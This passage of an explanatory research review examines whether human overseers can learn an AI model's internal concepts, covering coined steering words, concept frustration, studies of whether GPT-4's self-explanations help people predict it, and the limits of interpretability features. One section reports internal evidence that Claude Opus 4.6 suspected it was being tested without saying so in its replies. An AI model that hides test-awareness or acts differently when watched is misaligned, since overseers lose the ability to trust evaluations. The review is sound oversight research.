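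A machine-only synonym works as an instruction to the model, but it is more likely than an invented word to mislead an overseer. Nobody thinks they know what "leebish" means, but an English speaker who saw a feature labelled "lack" would probably look for texts about shortages.

In all these experiments, Gemma learned to respond to a new word, but no people tried to learn the concepts from the words or the descriptions. An overseer can type the new word and get the behaviour it stands for without knowing what that behaviour is. So the 92% measures how well people can control a model with a coined word, not how well they would learn a machine's concept from one.

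### When a machine's concepts disturb human ones

Lacking a concept can also make the concepts people already have seem inconsistent. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean slightly reduces both. This makes no sense to the traveller without the concept of depth on a round Earth.

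Parisini and colleagues say that two known concepts and a machine's pattern are frustrated if

*Z*₁₂ × *S*₁₃ × *S*₂₃ < 0

*Z*₁₂ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and *S*₁₃ and *S*₂₃ are the similarities between each of them and the machine's pattern. Each runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to differences that matter for the task. Suppose positive and negative sentiment have a similarity of −0.4, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to a third pattern. The product of the three similarities is −0.1, so the three are frustrated. The third pattern is similar to both kinds of sentiment, even though they are dissimilar to each other. It could be emotional intensity, since strongly worded text tends to be either very positive or very negative.

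All three relationships can hold at once, so this is a tension and not a logical contradiction, but it is still a useful warning that people may be missing something. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of models that had to reason through the known concepts. Unrestricted models did about equally well whether the missing concepts conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them.

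The researchers also used real data, including 28,000 news headlines that a model had to classify as sarcastic or not. They first gave the model only positive and negative sentiment as concepts, then added intensity, which reduced the frustration between the first two. Adding wing pattern to two other visible traits had the same effect in a model taught to distinguish gulls from terns. Both results only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.0488), and each came from ten training runs on overlapping data, which makes the evidence weaker than the *p*-value implies.

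The researchers had also chosen the supposedly unknown concepts themselves and could already name them. The method has not yet found a concept that nobody had thought of, and no people took part as learners. If it works more widely, it could help researchers decide which of a model's many features are worth teaching. Lessons would have to cover the old concepts too, since learners would need to revise how those relate. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero similarly had to weigh familiar ideas differently.

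### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An overseer needs to predict what a model will do, so a good test of an explanation is whether it improves people's predictions. Researchers call this simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested it with 28 people, using explanations that GPT-4 gave for its own answers.

Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. In a later phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, this is a gain of about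 14 correct predictions, which may be due to chance.

The gain in confidence may also come from having done the task once before. Even so, an explanation that makes overseers much more confident but hardly more accurate could do harm, because they may stop checking.

Judging by their comments, people did better when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, which led one participant to conclude that the model would call police work dangerous.

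Hong and Roth ran the same kind of test with AI judges instead of people, using a wider range of models and explanations. The explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. But AI judges were evidently a poor substitute for people on this task, because on the questions that people had also answered, the AI judge matched their predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

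*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that AI judges can bypass an explanation altogether, so a correct prediction does not necessarily show that the explanation was useful. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an AI judge predicted another model's answers best when the explanation quoted the sentence that had influenced the model most. Rewriting explanations in more fluent prose did not reliably help. Researchers keep using AI judges because studies with people are slow and expensive, but this tells them little about what an overseer would gain from the explanations.

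These were a model's explanations of its own answers, and they may have little to do with what happened inside it. Accurate descriptions of features might help people more. The same experiment could test this by giving feature descriptions to some participants and none to others.

### Where the comparison with human learners weakens

Learners in the colour and object experiments could see everything they needed to learn the distinctions. An overseer can read the text the model processes, but the property that activates a feature may be spread over thousands of words or depend on a calculation that no reader can do. Some features may matter mainly for what the model does next, leaving little for an overseer to notice in the text.

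A program could show a feature's activity beside the text, so that overseers would not have to perceive the property themselves. But they would be reading an instrument rather than learning the distinction, and they would still have to know what the instrument measures.

If the question is only whether a feature is active, feedback is easier to give for features than for retinas, because the teacher can measure the feature's activity exactly in any number of passages. The teacher can also change one word at a time and see whether the activity changes, which nobody can do with real patients' eyes. Training people this way seems feasible, and the experiments on category learning suggest that it could work for features with visible causes.

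The meaning of the activity is harder to establish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for descriptions suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They marked a conversation as suspicious if any of 50 randomly chosen points produced such a description. They marked more than 5% of the conversations in 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, and in 7 of those 10 sets the model never mentioned a suspicion in its replies. They marked 4% of real coding conversations. The rate generally fell when they made the test prompts more realistic.

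This is decent evidence that something inside the model differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that a feature for artificial-sounding prompts, or for the usual format of tests, would give the same results as a belief about being tested. Nobody can look up which interpretation is right in the way a teacher can look up a patient's sex, so overseers trained with feedback on these cases would learn to agree with the researchers' interpretation, whether or not it was correct.

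Features may also be less stable than the categories people usually learn. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found the output of sparse autoencoders fragile or unreliable. If a new autoencoder divides the same activity into different features, the category overseers learned may no longer be among them.

The lesson on retinas took about 15 minutes. At that rate, lessons on a million features would take 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. One person could study 8,000 features in a year, with no time to review them, and might end up no more accurate than the people who scored 66% on the retinas.

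Describing a model's internal activity directly in sentences removes the need for a list of features, but overseers still have a lot to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method produces about 500 tokens of description for each token of text, so describing all of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens for only one layer of the model. They consider it impractical to describe every token of a much longer text.

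Overseers will therefore see only the features or descriptions that researchers or other AI systems choose for them. The chess researchers could discard almost all the concepts they found because they needed only a few that grandmasters could learn. An overseer's selection has to include any feature that might reveal dangerous behaviour, even if it is hard to teach, and people may not know beforehand which features those are.
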